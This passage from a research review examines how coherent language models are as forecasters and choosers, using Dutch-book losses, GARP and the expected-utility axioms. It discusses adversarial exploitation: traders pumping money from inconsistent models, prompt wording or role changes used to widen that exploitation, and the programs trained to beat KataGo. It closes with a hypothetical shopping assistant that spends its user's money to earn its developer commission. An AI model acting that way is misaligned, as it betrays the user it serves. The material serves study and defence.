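| Largest error in P(large fall \| large move), if P(large move) = 0.32 | 0.013 | no limit |
| Guaranteed gain in Brier score from becoming coherent | at most 0.000004 | 0.003 to 0.04 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the bounds are informative. Changing each of its 14 forecasts by at most about 0.2 percentage points could make them perfectly coherent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the bound on the first conditional probability is almost useless, and the bound on the second is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

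The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although their sure losses differed by a factor of about 100. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But becoming coherent would guarantee GPT-OSS-120B almost no improvement in accuracy, so the correlation probably arises mainly because some models are better at both. Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would affect their Brier scores.

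These bounds cover only the events in the test. Adding questions can never lower the sure loss, and when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks, GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss rose by another 0.24 cents per dollar.

An earlier study found large violations in a model that reasons before it answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten logical relations between questions, such as an event and its negation. They measured a violation by what a trader could win from a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the trader's guaranteed profit is

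V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A model fails the check if V is at least 0.01, which is about the value when it gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average V of 0.07 on the event–negation pairs from forecasting websites and failed on 58% of them. By the formula, that average is as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.75 to its negation. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, those probabilities would cost 12.5 cents per dollar staked.

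The two measures can give different results, however. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so a bettor with either pair loses 5 cents per dollar staked. But V is 0.057 for the second pair, almost six times its value for the first, because V gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

### Choices between outcomes

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two statements about the state of the world. They found that a utility function fitted the choices well and larger models were more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar object that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that genuine preferences should also predict choices in new cases.

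They took 100 of these statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had the models compare every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. As a statement improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over a given alternative. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But on average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences of choice rates never went down. The table gives this percentage for some of the models.

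| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than size does. That is true of the GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

The test is very strict about small drops, since a drop from 50% to 48% at any step makes the whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a small drop, only about 61% of sequences would pass. But the test is lenient toward models that ignore the improvements, because a model that always chose the alternative would score 100%. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its choices changed little on average as the statements improved.

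The most serious failures are cycles. Suppose a model prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some alternative, and that alternative to version 5. No utility function fits these choices, so the bounds for expected utility don't apply. Every such cycle makes a sequence go down somewhere, so cycles can affect at most about 20% of the sequences for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 59% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

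In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders. To test continuity, they offered a model a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble only once. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. But in the tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their money, so those tests partly measure whether a model can calculate an expected value.

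Tak and colleagues count how often a model violates an axiom, whereas Chambers and Echenique's bounds depend on the size of the largest violation. Even the improved bound would be loose if an experimenter used the same 5-point steps to measure how much a model values different lotteries and found no violations of reduction. Each value could still be off by 0.025, so ε could be as large as 0.05. With eight prizes, the model's utility could then differ from an expected utility by up to 0.15. An adviser who maximized that expected utility could leave the model up to 0.30 worse off, on a scale where the best prize is worth 1 more than the worst.

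*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a model's next-word probabilities to measure how closely it satisfies the axioms. For a choice between A and B, perfect completeness means the model puts no probability on any other answer. This suggests an ε-relaxation of completeness, but the bounds for expected utility still require exact completeness.

Some inconsistencies would be easy to exploit. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues pointed out that a trader could use Dutch books and money pumps directly against language models. Tak and colleagues found a possible opportunity when they asked models to price everyday objects such as mugs. On average, all the models demanded less to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, whereas people usually demand more. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a trader could buy it from the model, sell it back and make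 $2 each time.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports the oldest of these results, which is also among the most favourable. GPT-3.5 repeatedly divided budgets between two goods. For each of four kinds of decision, between 81 and 95 of 100 runs had no GARP violations. According to Andrews, the average Afriat index was above 0.997 for every kind. At 0.997, the earlier bound limits overspending to about 30 cents on a $100 budget. This bound is informative, but it doesn't show that the model's purchases are close to those of an exact maximizer.

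### Opponents who look for the worst case

The Go program KataGo plays better than any human, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to beat it. These programs eventually won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though they were not good at Go in general. The programs led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't defend it until it was too late. Human experts learned to win the same way.

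KataGo makes few serious mistakes in ordinary games, so its average error is small. But its exploitability per game is close to the maximum, because an opponent can repeatedly create positions that almost never occur in ordinary games.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of these positions, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found variations of the same trick.

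The measurements on language models are mostly averages too. GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss averaged 0.2 cents per dollar, but it was at least 1 cent per dollar for 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make the model's forecasts ten times as incoherent. A trader who could choose both the questions and their wording might therefore win far more than the average, and nobody has established an upper limit.

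### Different roles and easy tests

A model can be consistent in each of two roles and still contradict itself between them. Tak and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as if it felt a particular emotion. Without such instructions, it chose between a sure payment and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. When it acted afraid, it almost never gambled, and when it acted angry, it gambled even if the sure payment was worth more. Its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly. But a trader who controlled the prompt could buy a gamble from the model when it acted afraid and sell it back at a higher price when it acted angry.

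Role instructions can also reduce consistency within a role. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which models satisfied GARP substantially less often when told to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. This makes the test fairer, but the resulting bound applies only to that role.

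Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) go further by arguing that a system needn't have one utility function for everything it does. They suggest that developers could deliberately build tools whose preferences are coherent only within one task. If they are right, disagreement between a system's roles isn't necessarily a defect, although it still matters if the same trader can deal with several of them.

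A high score may also mean the test is easy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including the one for negation. The GARP test of GPT-3.5 was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated the axiom, but a chooser following a simple rule of thumb could still have passed. Andrews adds that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that researchers can give language models much harder tests than they can give people.

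### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using measures of incoherence as training penalties. A developer would generate questions whose logical relations are known, collect the model's answers, and penalize the model for any Dutch book those answers allow. For purchases, the penalty would be one minus Afriat's index. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a training objective based on bounded Dutch books. A second model could search for questions that reveal new inconsistencies, including different wordings of the same question.

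Andrews needed a new measure for choices under uncertainty. Echenique, Imai and Saito's distance from expected utility depends only on how the payoffs rank by size, so it often stays the same when a model improves slightly. Andrews's index E counts a difference between two payoffs only if the smaller is less than a fraction e of the larger. E is the largest e at which the comparisons that count are consistent with expected utility.

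Suppose two assets pay out in different states. When they cost $2 and $1, a model buys four units of the first and two of the second. When the prices swap, it buys two of the first and four of the second. It buys more of the expensive asset both times, which no risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would do. E is 0.5, because the smaller payoff is half the larger one. If training changes the purchases to 3.4 units of the expensive asset and 3.2 of the cheaper one both times, E rises to 0.94. The older measure doesn't change, so it would give training no signal of progress.

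Some evidence suggests that training can reduce incoherence. Andrews cites an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests fell even though its training had not included those tests. Neither experiment used Andrews's penalties.

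Other results are less encouraging. Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by comparing its answers to related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the corrections, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly made transitive choices, but all the violations were in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. Some kinds of training may therefore make models less coherent.

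Andrews argues that his penalties have an advantage over separate checks. If a penalty based on de Finetti's theorem is zero, no other test of the same answers can find an incoherence. This guarantee doesn't extend to questions outside the training set. KataGo's attackers found new ways to win after each round of training, and a trader might similarly find new questions that the model answers incoherently.

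Andrews also warns that coherence doesn't make a model's beliefs accurate or its goals good. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow has a sure loss of zero. A shopping assistant that always spent its user's money on whatever earned its developer the most commission could satisfy GARP perfectly.
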